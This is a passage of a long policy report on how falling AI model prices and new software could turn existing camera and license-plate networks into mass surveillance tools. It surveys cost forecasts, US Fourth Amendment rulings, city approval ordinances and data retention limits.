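| Only 5% of frames need a model | $16 | $1.6 billion |
| The model also writes 100 tokens about each frame, at five times the input price | $473 | $47 billion |
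| Willison's price per photograph | $78 | $7.8 billion |
| Stanley's price per hour of video | $876 | $88 billion |

The frame rate makes the biggest difference. A program that samples one frame every ten seconds will miss most handovers, so the searches that intelligence officers describe would often need a higher, more expensive frame rate.

Filtering lowers the cost, because a motion detector costs almost nothing to run and can discard frames in which nothing has changed. The savings depend on the place, since a camera in a stairwell may need a model for far fewer than 5% of its frames and a camera above a busy street for nearly all of them. If 5% of all frames needed a model, a year of watching would cost less than the $2 billion data center that the National Security Agency built in Utah.

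These figures leave out the cost of sending the video to the model and paying people to check the results. They also apply only to connected cameras, and most cameras in the United States are not connected.

Few users would want to watch every camera. At Patel's price, a town would pay about $31,500 a year to watch 100 cameras, less than it costs to employ one guard. Watching Moscow's nearly 300,000 city cameras would cost about $95 million a year. Watching a small network therefore becomes affordable years before watching a large one, so no single date applies to all networks.

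### Will the price fall tenfold every year?

Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. The bill would then be about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and might fall to about $3 million by 2030.

The research group Epoch AI measured how fast prices fall. It took the scores of leading models on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched each score over time. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. A tenfold drop is near the slow end of this range, so the assumption looks cautious at first.

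The 40-fold annual fall is the slope of a fitted line that starts above the first actual price and ends below the last one. Actual prices fell about 27-fold a year, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 cents for Phi 4, a model that matched it, in December 2024. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest drops will continue, since they all came in the last year it studied.

Other measured declines are slower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.23-fold on another. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Du's figures probably understate the trend that matters here, the falling price of a given level of performance, because they follow market tiers, and the models in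 a tier improve over time.

The table shows what each rate would do to Patel's bill.

| Yearly fall in price | Where it comes from | Cost in March 2028 | When the cost reaches $315 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | $20 million | Mid-2027 |
| 10-fold | Patel's assumption | $315 million | March 2028 |
| 9-fold | Epoch AI, slowest case | $390 million | Spring 2028 |
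| 3.2-fold | Harder mathematics test in *The Price of Progress* | $3.0 billion | Early 2030 |
| 1.9-fold | Du, economy models | $8.9 billion | Mid-2033 |

Two features of Patel's plan make the slower rows more likely. First, it uses an open-source model, and *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the prices of openly licensed models fell significantly less than prices overall. Second, it starts from a very low price. Patel's next tenfold drop, to 1 cent per million tokens, would go well below the 7 cents charged for the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data. The price of matching GPT-3, the least demanding level Epoch AI tracked, fell from 20 cents in December 2023 to 7 cents in October 2024, less than threefold in ten months.

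The best models still cost far more. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, charges 6 yuan, a little under a dollar, per million input tokens for its Doubao 2.1 Pro, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). In October 2026 Google priced Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million tokens, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Patel's plan would cost about $270 billion a year at Doubao's price and $630 billion at Gemini's. This is consistent with prices falling fast, because the fall applies to a fixed level of ability and the newest models keep getting better. The forecast therefore depends on whether a 10-cent model is good enough.

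Patel thinks the best models of early 2027 may be able to support mass surveillance, and that open-source models will follow by late 2027 or 2028. On that view, a company that refuses to sell its model for surveillance delays a government by about a year. Patel does not say how to test whether a model has reached this level, so the prediction will be hard to check.

### Are there enough computers?

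A price is meaningful only if someone can supply the quantity needed. Processing one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras would take 10 billion tokens a second, or about 26 quadrillion a month.

Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, according to its chief executive's speech *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Its APIs, through which other companies use its models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, Rijo reports. ByteDance's Doubao models process more than 180 trillion tokens a day. China as a whole uses more than 500 trillion a day (TechNode, *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026).

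| Use | Tokens per month |
|---|---|
| Patel's plan | 26 quadrillion |
| Patel's plan, if 5% of frames need a model | 1.3 quadrillion |
| All of China, June 2026 | Over 15 quadrillion |
| Doubao, June 2026 | Over 5.4 quadrillion |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion |
| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 1.4 quadrillion |

Nobody could have bought enough tokens for the full plan in 2026, since it would need eight times as many as Google processed in May and more than all of China used in June. Even the filtered version would need nearly as many as all the companies using Google's APIs combined.

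This obstacle may not last long. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens to 480 trillion and then to 3.2 quadrillion in two years. If it keeps growing almost sevenfold a year, it will pass 26 quadrillion in the summer of 2027. If it grows only as fast as Google's API traffic, which more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, it will pass that level in autumn 2027. Paying customers will be using that capacity, however, and a surveillance program would have to outbid them.

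Comparing token counts also probably exaggerates the shortage, because a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one. Running 26 quadrillion tokens through a 10-cent model would occupy fewer chips than running the same number through Gemini 4. The cost of Patel's plan is not out of proportion either, since Google expected to invest $180 to $190 billion in 2026, about six times as much.

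### The price of following a suspect

An older method compares a new technique with whatever police used before it. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case, police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had once been safe from such tracking because it was difficult and costly, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014) supplied figures in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

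The estimate started with the cost of an FBI agent, which was about $131,000 a year with benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. To follow someone unnoticed, agents form a box around the target so that one of them can always continue the pursuit. Five agents in five cars cost $250 an hour in pay and $25 an hour in running costs. A radio beeper hidden in the target's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, plus a $40 monthly fee, for a total of $240 for the month.

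| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 |
| One car and a beeper | $105 |
| GPS device | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the network operator | $0.04 to $4.17 |

GPS tracking was about 770 times cheaper than following someone with five cars and almost 300 times cheaper than using a beeper. The beeper cost less than the cars, but saved less than two-thirds of their cost. Bankston and Soltani proposed as a rule of thumb that when a new technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, a protection has disappeared and the law should replace it. They noted that the FBI had 3,000 active GPS devices and would have needed 15,000 agents to follow as many people on the road, more than the 13,785 it had.

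The rule is simple and relies on facts anyone can look up, whereas a test based on what the public expects depends on guesses about what police do. Bankston and Soltani admit that the rule's threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it to fit a few court cases, and for month-long tracking any number from 3 to about 290 would have separated the beeper from the GPS device equally well.

Applying the rule to installed cameras requires counting the cost of reviewing information, which Bankston and Soltani excluded. They counted only the cost of gathering it, but a camera's owner has already paid to gather the footage, and AI reduces the cost of reviewing it.

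If one agent at $50 an hour watches sixteen screens, the agent costs about $3.13 per camera per hour. At Patel's sampling rate, an hour of video is 360,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, cost $15 per million tokens in Epoch AI's data, so processing that hour would have cost $5.40, more than the agent. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, cost 50 cents per million, or 18 cents an hour, about a seventeenth of the agent's cost. The price therefore fell below a tenth of the agent's cost within four months, about eleven months before Flock launched language search for its cameras.

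On this rough calculation, the rule would have given almost a year's warning. But it compares only cost. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model that would have missed much of what was on the screens, as would an agent watching sixteen of them. The rule also detects a drop in cost only after a company has published its price, so a forecaster has to add a price trend to predict a future date.

### Which condition is missing?

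An auditor marks which of the five conditions for a usable capability a network lacks: coverage, kept recordings, access, a good enough model and someone to act. This doesn't require an opinion about the progress of AI.

If a sensor network lacks only the AI model needed for a capability, its owner can expect to gain that capability as soon as someone sells the software. Police departments with Flock cameras were in that position in 2024, so an auditor could have told a town council that the town would get whatever the next model could do.

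If something else is missing, the auditor notes who could supply it and how long that would take. Both vary widely. Flock opened a camera in Mountain View to the whole country by changing one setting, the Hamburg police would have needed months to load the rest of their footage, and shopkeepers on a street might never agree to connect their recorders.

A council can do such an audit before it signs a contract, years before the software exists. But an audit can't predict when the software will arrive, and it is limited by the auditor's information. Mountain View's police, for instance, did not know who had access to their data. An auditor who examines one network at a time can also miss what happens when somebody joins two of them, as Flock did with its Nova tool.

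Owners of sensor networks tend to ask only what they themselves could do with them. To see the danger that Tehran's traffic cameras posed to Iran's leaders, an Iranian official would have had to fill in the same list for Israel.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

A forecaster can estimate when software will be accurate enough for a task by setting a threshold in advance and tracking test scores as they approach it. For example, to follow someone past ten cameras nine times out of ten, software has to be right about 99% of the time at each camera, if its errors are independent.

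NIST's 2015 and 2024 video tests of face recognition provide two data points for such a trend. If the miss rate keeps halving at its average pace over those nine years, it will reach the threshold at very different times in different places.

| Scene | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 | Time to halve | Year it reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public space | 26% | 1% | 1.9 years | 2024 |
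| Sports arena | 24% | 3% | 3.0 years | 2029 |
| Airport concourse | 35% | 5% | 3.2 years | 2031 |
| TV and press footage | 62% | 20% | 5.5 years | 2048 |

The dates range from 2024 to 2048, so quoting any one of them would be misleading. Progress on footage from a city's own streets would have yet another pace. Two measurements also can't show whether progress was steady. It probably wasn't, because developers switched to deep neural networks during this period and may have made much of the gain at once. The projection is better for setting limits. It suggests that well-placed cameras can already support this kind of tracking and that awkward footage may not support it for a long time, unless a new kind of model breaks the trend.

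Forecasters can't yet extrapolate a trend for behavior search, because the main tests of it on surveillance video date from 2026 and there are no earlier scores to compare. In the crime-video test of Cavasin and colleagues, the most selective model would need an error rate about 5,000 times lower to raise only one false alarm per camera per day. That is a little over twelve halvings, which would take about 40 years at the pace of improvement seen in the airport concourse, or less than four years if the error rate fell tenfold every year. Forecasters would learn a great deal from testing each year's best models on the same footage.

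Thresholds also need a written definition before anyone sees the results. Without one, enthusiasts will announce success when a demonstration impresses them, and sceptics will ask for something harder. But even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the model, and a police force whose model reaches it may still lack officers or connected cameras.

### Release notes and purchase orders

Vendors usually announce new functions because they want to sell them, and public agencies leave purchase records. Both can show a jump shortly before it happens. For example, Flock announced video from its installed plate readers in advance, and the British government's order for facial recognition vans is a more reliable guide to where the technology will go next than any benchmark.

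These records have dates and concern particular networks, so they are useful to a town council or a journalist. But they rarely give more than a few months' notice, and vendors exaggerate. Stanley quotes someone in the industry saying that companies had marketed the older video software "way beyond real-life performance". The head of the security company Ambient.ai called the newer models the most significant development in the history of video analysis. When IPVM tested a product built on such a model, some results were extremely impressive and others extremely bad.

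The larger problem is that the changes most typical of installed networks leave the fewest traces. A department that gets a function through a free update does not issue a purchase order. Intelligence services do not publish procurement notices, so there was none for the software that Israel used on Tehran's cameras.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Campaigners and security experts foresaw this development some years in advance. The ACLU's *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019) argued that software would soon let cameras analyze video as well as record it. It described programs that monitor a live feed and alert a person when certain conditions are met.

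Stanley reported that by March 2025 most commercial surveillance cameras included some form of video analysis, so the prediction about equipment had come true within six years. The abilities lagged behind because models that combine images and language became popular only after the ACLU wrote its report.

Searching stored footage also came before reliable live monitoring, which is not the order the image of a robot guard suggests. By 2026 police and intelligence officers were searching stored footage with ordinary sentences, but software that continuously watches every street and reliably reports suspicious behavior is still not in general use because of false alarms. Stanley's 2025 article gives no timetable and says that nobody knows how capable the technology will become or how quickly.

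Schneier, a security expert, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would enable mass spying, just as computers and networks had enabled mass surveillance. Schneier used "surveillance" to mean collecting facts such as where people went and whom they called, and "spying" to mean learning what they said. Spying had required a person to listen, and a model that summarizes conversations removes that requirement. In June 2026, after the Financial Times described language search, Schneier returned to the argument and singled out the ability to ask questions about video as the interesting development.

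The 2023 essay was right that cheap interpretation would let people query stored recordings, but it was mainly about conversations, and the best-documented uses by 2026 involve cameras. Video search may have come first, or agencies that analyze phone calls in bulk may keep quiet about it while Flock advertises. The public record isn't enough to tell which.

Judge Richard Posner had a similar idea in 2007, in a ruling that Bankston and Soltani quote. He compared mass tracking by GPS to hiring another ten million police officers to follow every vehicle in the country. Networks of plate readers now do a rough version of this without a device on any car. Posner, the ACLU and Schneier all predicted the direction correctly, but none gave a date or a number, so their predictions can't be used to judge how well people forecast the timing.

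More recent forecasts about AI in general do contain numbers. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

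Anyone who extends a benchmark trend should therefore treat the resulting date as more likely too late than too early. This lesson may not carry over fully to cameras, because researchers can give a model endless practice on mathematics problems with checkable answers, while labelled surveillance video is scarce and often private. It applies even less to adoption. Most police forces in England and Wales had still not adopted live facial recognition years after the software was ready, so a forecaster could have predicted the model too late and its use by police too early.

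People can check Patel's forecast, unlike most on this subject. It implies that a model as good as the one that cost 10 cents per million tokens in March 2026 will cost about 1 cent in March 2027. If it costs 5 cents, Du's rate will look more accurate, and the full bill will stay in the billions into the 2030s.

### The decision to connect

Cost is the part of the forecast that can be dated, though only roughly. A town could afford to run a model over its cameras well before 2026. A single federal agency could now pay for filtered monitoring of the whole country, if it could get enough computers. The price of unfiltered monitoring will fall to a few hundred million dollars a year sometime between 2027 and 2033, depending on which price trend continues.

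Forecasts of when models will be accurate enough span a wider range of dates. Tracking people by face is already feasible on good footage but may be decades away on the worst. Forecasts for recognizing behavior will remain very imprecise until someone repeats the tests.

Trends can't predict when somebody will decide to connect a network. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency interpreted a 2001 law, which allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, as permission to collect the whole country's phone records. The agency did so for years with the approval of a secret court. Outsiders could have known exactly what it cost to store phone records without knowing that the program existed.

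People can sometimes foresee how an authority will respond to a shock. Police in Hamburg and in France turned to existing cameras after riots, and Iran put up new ones after protests. In 2015, nobody could have given the date of the Hamburg riots, but it would have been reasonable to predict that police would respond to any riots by asking for the trains' recordings and looking for software to search them.

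A legislature can use such a prediction to see what to prepare for and how little time there is afterwards. The Hamburg police began loading their footage more than four months after the riots and started searching it after eight months. With current models, an agency that already has the files could start searching within days.

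## Do courts and approval rules notice a software upgrade?

Courts and councils react much more slowly than an agency that already has the files. Judges examine a surveillance system when somebody brings a case, and councils examine one when they have a contract to approve. A software update doesn't by itself trigger either review, so a camera network can gain a function without a judge or council examining it.

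When a case does come, it takes years to resolve. In June 2019, Virginia police asked Google for data on the phones near a robbed credit union, and the US Supreme Court ruled on that request in June 2026. If a clearly better model comes out every six months, fourteen would come out in those seven years.

### From a radio beeper to a phone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search. The first dispute over a new technique is therefore usually whether it counts as a search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

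In *Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone can see a car on a public road. The defendant objected that police could then watch any citizen in the same way. The Court replied that if surveillance ever became that sweeping, judges could decide then whether different principles applied.

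In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents had pointed a thermal imager at a private home. The device detected only heat coming from the house, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that using it was a search. The Court wrote that its rule had to take account of better systems "already in use or in development". The rule therefore doesn't need a new court case each time a manufacturer improves the imager.

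*Carpenter* (2018) applied the same principle to stored data. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, at an average of 101 locations a day. The Court ruled that this was a search. It reasoned that following someone for long had once taken great effort, but police could now do it afterwards without having chosen a suspect in advance. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the records let the government "travel back in time", limited only by the five years for which most phone companies kept them. When the government objected that mast records were less precise than GPS, the Court answered with the *Kyllo* rule about systems in development.

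The Court also called its decision in *Carpenter* narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. It did not say whether a camera is still conventional once software can search its footage for a described person.

### Two hours of location data

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. Police had received two hours of movements for nine of the 19 users near a credit union, including Chatrie.

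The government argued that two hours of location data reveals too little for the Fourth Amendment to protect. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can be private. Her second reply, which matters more for technology that keeps changing, was that Fourth Amendment protection, where it exists, does not depend on how much the police collect, because officers cannot know beforehand what they will find. Officers could also choose their two hours from a database that covered everything, so the short period limited their power very little.

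The rule for phone location doesn't depend on how much a particular tool can extract, so it stays the same when the tool improves. A judge doesn't have to measure the tool's performance.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in the main dissent that the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had since moved the records to users' own devices and nobody could repeat the procedure. He thought a ruling on an obsolete technique could affect other techniques in unforeseen ways, and he recalled the Court's own warning not to "embarrass the future". He also thought that legislatures should have the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation.

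On the substance, Alito relied on a 1976 ruling that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of their transactions. Chatrie had likewise chosen to share his movements with a company, since phones work without Location History and most Google account holders had not turned it on. The police had asked for two hours of data centered on a public place, compared with a week or more in *Carpenter*. Alito also asked why location should have more protection than card payments, which can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and the decision to hear the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in this data.

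The majority had good answers on the facts. Google had prompted users repeatedly and warned Android owners that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. The second-stage data also showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital. Alito's question about payment records is harder, and the majority did not settle it. His point about obsolescence is right about Google but not about location data in general. NC Criminal Law notes that Starbucks, for example, collects customers' precise locations through its app and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

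The ruling left open whether a warrant for everyone in an area can ever be valid. It also may not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over whether the ruling extends to other requests that start without a suspect, such as asking a company to match a photograph against its database of faces. The ruling does not decide whether police need a warrant to run a new model over footage from their own cameras.

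### "Not today"

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, sued the city in 2024 over its license plate readers. On January 27, 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. He accepted that plate readers could become so intrusive that using them would be an unconstitutional search, but his answer on whether Norfolk's had reached that point was "not today".

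Davis was applying a test from *Carpenter*, which depends on whether the police can reconstruct the whole of a person's movements. His court also had to follow a 2021 decision by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, about planes that had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for some twelve hours a day. The Fourth Circuit ruled that looking through 45 days of these images without a warrant was unconstitutional, even though people appeared only as blurred dots.

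| | Phone masts (*Carpenter*) | Planes over Baltimore | Plate readers in Norfolk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wherever the phone connected | About 90% of the city, in daylight | 176 cameras at 75 places |
| Sightings of one person | 101 a day on average | Continuous while outdoors | 2 to 3 a day for each plaintiff's car |
| Follows people into buildings | Yes | No | No |
| Records kept | Up to five years | 45 days | 21 days |
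| Result | Search | Search | No search |

Norfolk has more than 1,700 miles of road, so there was one camera site for every 23 miles. Schmidt's and Arrington's cars were among the 5% that the system recorded most often, but on days with several sightings, the average gap between sightings was 45 to 50 minutes. Given these figures, the judge's conclusion that the cameras did not record all their movements is hard to dispute.

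The figures measure the cameras, though, and a software upgrade can let police learn more from the same sightings. Experts for the plaintiffs showed that modeling could help reconstruct a likely route between two cameras, but Davis distinguished such an inference from a record of where the car went. He also reasoned that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, by tailing someone or collecting doorbell footage, the less the plate readers themselves can be said to track anyone. An AI agent could do part of that work, for instance by searching the doorbell videos, and police would then need less effort to fill the same gaps. Davis might still answer that the doorbell cameras, and not the plate readers, had revealed the person's movements.

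The case also dealt only with the system as it was at the time. The experts analyzed sightings from early 2025, before Flock announced video from its plate readers. Davis considered only the functions Norfolk used, not any that Flock might offer other customers. He noted in a footnote that the outcome might differ for a city with a camera at every corner.

The plaintiffs could contest the collection and storage of the pictures because the cameras photographed their cars, but they could not contest searches of the database because the police had never looked up their plates outside the lawsuit. New software mostly changes the searches, so people an upgrade exposes may be unable to sue until they learn that somebody has searched for them.

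A ruling of "not today" makes the network's legality depend on a capability that can change the next day, and nobody is responsible for checking again. Norfolk does not have to tell the court when Flock adds a function. Another resident would have to bring a new case, pay for new experts and show that the balance had shifted. Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) includes a similar limit, welcoming the ruling as a win for the technology "as it is responsibly deployed today".

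Schmidt and Arrington appealed. In April 2026 several groups, including the ACLU, filed briefs supporting them. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, stressed that police can combine plate data with other records to identify people. The Policing Project, in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, likewise asked the judges to consider the readers as part of a wider surveillance system. There was no sign of a Fourth Circuit ruling by early December 2026.

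*Chatrie* came after Davis's decision and gives the appeal judges arguments for both sides. The Supreme Court refused to excuse an intrusion just because it was small, which weakens a test based on how many sightings the police have. But Kagan also stressed that phones reveal movements in private places, while plate readers record cars on public roads.

### The same facts, different answers

Nearly every court that considered plate readers before 2026 ruled that using them was not a Fourth Amendment search, and some courts still ruled this way after *Chatrie*. A federal court did so in September, according to the headline of Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), and so did a court in Ohio, according to Frank's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (2026). Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, disagreed in October and called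 the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026).

A deputy in that case had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that the search returned a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. That is about two sightings a day, roughly the rate that Davis had found harmless in Norfolk. The judges disagreed more about how much of this tracking the Constitution allows than about what the cameras could do.

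Hill warned that plate readers could come to resemble a fleet of drones hovering over a whole city. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected that reasoning and held that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock's capabilities.

Lewis's wording comes from a 2024 ruling on plate readers in Richmond, Virginia, and Davis had quoted it too. Between the Richmond ruling and the Alabama one, Flock added language search, among other functions. Each judge had reason to rule only on the facts, since a court that guesses at future functions may forbid a tool over a function nobody ever builds. The administrative court in Hamburg had reasoned the same way about the police's face database. But if every court leaves later capabilities to later cases, a tool's capabilities can grow for years between rulings.

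The legal scholar Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent cases suggest plate readers are unconstitutional. That may prove right, but Lewis ruled the other way two weeks later, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling. Until an appeals court decides, a driver's protection depends as much on the judge as on the software.

### Should judges wait?

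Law professor Orin Kerr argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that judges try to keep the balance of power between police and public roughly constant as technology changes. Courts tighten the rules when a technology makes it much easier for police to gather evidence, as in *Kyllo*, and loosen them when it helps criminals. For example, cars let smugglers drive away before an officer could get a warrant, so in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without one.

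The theory fits *Chatrie* well, since Kagan wrote that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. The theory also resembles Surden's argument about losing the barriers that effort once imposed, though Surden addressed lawmakers and Kerr describes what judges already do.

Kerr adds that judges should usually wait until a technology has stabilized, because to restore a balance they need to know how far the technology has moved it, and early on they can only guess. Kerr's 2004 article, *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, also argued that legislatures are better placed than courts to write rules for changing technology. Legislatures can gather information widely and amend outdated statutes, whereas a court sees one set of facts and its precedents are hard to undo.

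Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, replied in 2005 that legislatures do not keep up with new technology either. Congress had left the main American statute on electronic communications, passed in 1986, largely unchanged while the internet developed. Statutes also leave gaps, and judges can learn about a technology from expert witnesses.

The history of phone surveillance supports both sides. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line was not a search, and it did not reverse itself until 1967. Kerr can say that the Court ruled too early and got it wrong, while critics can point to the 39 years in which people had no constitutional protection against wiretaps. Geofence warrants are a more recent example of the drawbacks of waiting, since police used them by the thousand before the Supreme Court ruled. But waiting spared the Court from ruling on the first version of the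 technique, and people had some protection in the meantime because magistrates approved each warrant.

Kerr's advice that courts wait for a technology to stabilize is hard to apply to installed sensors. The software behind a pole-mounted plate reader may keep changing for a long time, so a court that waits for it to settle may wait indefinitely, while a court that looks only at the hardware may think the technology is already stable. Virginia's legislature did act in 2025, with rules on retention, sharing and permitted uses, and Davis treated the statute as some evidence of what the public accepts. Kerr recommends this division of labor between courts and legislatures, but few places have such a law.

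### Streetlights in San Diego

Local approval rules are meant to work earlier than courts, before a city uses a tool. San Diego wrote its rules after finding out that the sensor units on its streetlights contained cameras. In 2016 the city council had approved a plan to replace thousands of streetlights with more efficient ones and fit many of them with sensors, to save energy and gather data on things like traffic and parking.

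In 2018, detectives investigating a killing downtown realized that the streetlights might have recorded it, and they obtained the video. Police later used the footage in hundreds of cases. Many residents learned in 2019 that the lights could film them. After protests, the mayor cut off access in September 2020 until the city had rules, and in 2022 the council adopted an ordinance on surveillance technology.

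The streetlights had coverage and recordings from the start, and police gained access to them later without any improvement in the AI model. The purchase had triggered a council vote, as purchases usually do, but the council voted on traffic sensors. Once the ordinance existed, the police had to ask openly. In 2023 the council approved 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers, against the advice of the city's new privacy board.

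### What the ordinances require

Roughly two dozen American cities and counties have passed ordinances on surveillance technology. Most are based on a model the ACLU promoted, and their drafters foresaw that a tool might change after a city bought it.

Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires city staff to get council approval before they acquire surveillance technology. They also need approval to use existing technology, or the information it provides, for a purpose, in a manner or in a location that the council has not approved. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance has a similar trigger, tied to a written policy for each technology. In New York, a 2020 law requires the police to publish an addendum when they acquire an enhancement to a surveillance tool or use the tool in a way they have not disclosed. New York's law comes closest to naming a software upgrade, but it requires only publication, not approval.

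Whether an upgrade needs new approval in Oakland or San Francisco therefore depends on the meaning of "purpose" and "manner", and on how broadly the approved policy describes them. The table shows how that trigger applies to some possible changes to a city's plate readers and cameras.

| Change to approved cameras | Does it need fresh approval? |
|---|---|
| Live video from devices that took still pictures | Probably, as a new manner of use |
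| Language search for vehicles | Yes if the policy allows only plate lookups, probably not if it allows searches by appearance |
| Alerts about suspicious movement patterns | Probably, unless the policy already covers automatic alerts |
| A better model behind an existing search box | Probably not |

The last row shows the largest gap. When face recognition improved on NIST's public-space videos, the purpose, manner and place of a face search stayed the same. A city that had approved the 2015 software would have had a far more powerful tool in 2024, but a trigger based on those three factors would not clearly have sent it back to the council. These rules respond much better to new functions than to existing functions that become more accurate.

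A new function can also avoid review, because the department that wants the upgrade usually makes the first decision about whether it counts as a new use. A policy that permits cameras "to investigate crime" would cover almost anything a detective might type into a search box.

### How the rules have worked

In San Francisco, a new use of existing cameras has triggered review. In 2022 the police wanted to watch live video from privately owned cameras and had to ask the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, which approved a trial with conditions after a public debate. In March 2024, however, voters passed a measure that lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they bring a policy to the board, long enough for the technology to become part of ordinary police work.

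The New York police grouped related tools under shared policies, and the city's Department of Investigation warned in 2022 that this could let the police introduce a new tool without publishing anything about it. San Diego's ordinance, by contrast, covered so many existing technologies that the city could not review them all on schedule, and the council later extended the deadline and narrowed the rules. Requiring a review of every software change would add to that kind of backlog, because vendors release updates constantly and most of them matter only to IT staff.

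These ordinances also bind the city's staff, but the vendor controls the software. Flock's nationwide setting bypassed Mountain View's written policy without the police knowing. An approval rule works only if someone at the city knows there is something to approve. Berkeley has had an ordinance like Oakland's since 2018, but its police oversight board still wanted a consent clause in the Flock contract.

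## Which limits can be set before the upgrade, and do they hold?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why rules for a technology tend to come too early or too late, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

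Collingridge's dilemma applies only partly to installed sensors. Cities have already bought the cameras and police rely on them, so the easiest time to control the equipment has passed. But the software that would give the cameras a new power may not have arrived yet, and a council can still limit that power before it does. The council can also know more than Collingridge assumed, because an audit of the five conditions shows what a network would gain from a better model.

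Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct later at low cost. Some limits on a camera network cost little to add after installation. An operator can shorten a retention period by changing the settings, but has to send a crew to every pole to remove the cameras.

### Deleting sooner

Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven in August 2026, but the new default applies to new police customers, according to Flock Safety. Existing customers keep their current period unless they change it. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, justified the cut by saying that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. The ACLU quotes a broader version of this claim that covers all searches. Langley's figure excludes searches for a complete plate number, which are the ones that reconstruct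 one driver's movements.

The figure also doesn't measure how often detectives wanted to look further back than their department's data went. It counts searches rather than cases. A detective usually looks into a burglary the next morning, but a murder suspect's name may come up three weeks later, and that one search may matter more than a hundred next-day searches.

Retention periods can be compared using the recording rate from the Norfolk lawsuit, where the city's license plate readers recorded each plaintiff's car two to three times a day. The last column is again based on the assumption that a clearly better model comes out every six months.

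| Retention period | Example | Sightings of such a car on file | Share of recordings since the last model that the next one can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Flock's former default | 60 to 90 | 1 in 6 |
| 7 days | Flock's new default | 14 to 21 | 1 in 26 |
| 48 hours | ACLU's recommendation | 4 to 6 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire's law | Usually none | 1 in 88,000 |

A week of data includes every weekly appointment once, so it can show that someone visited a clinic but not that they go there every Tuesday.

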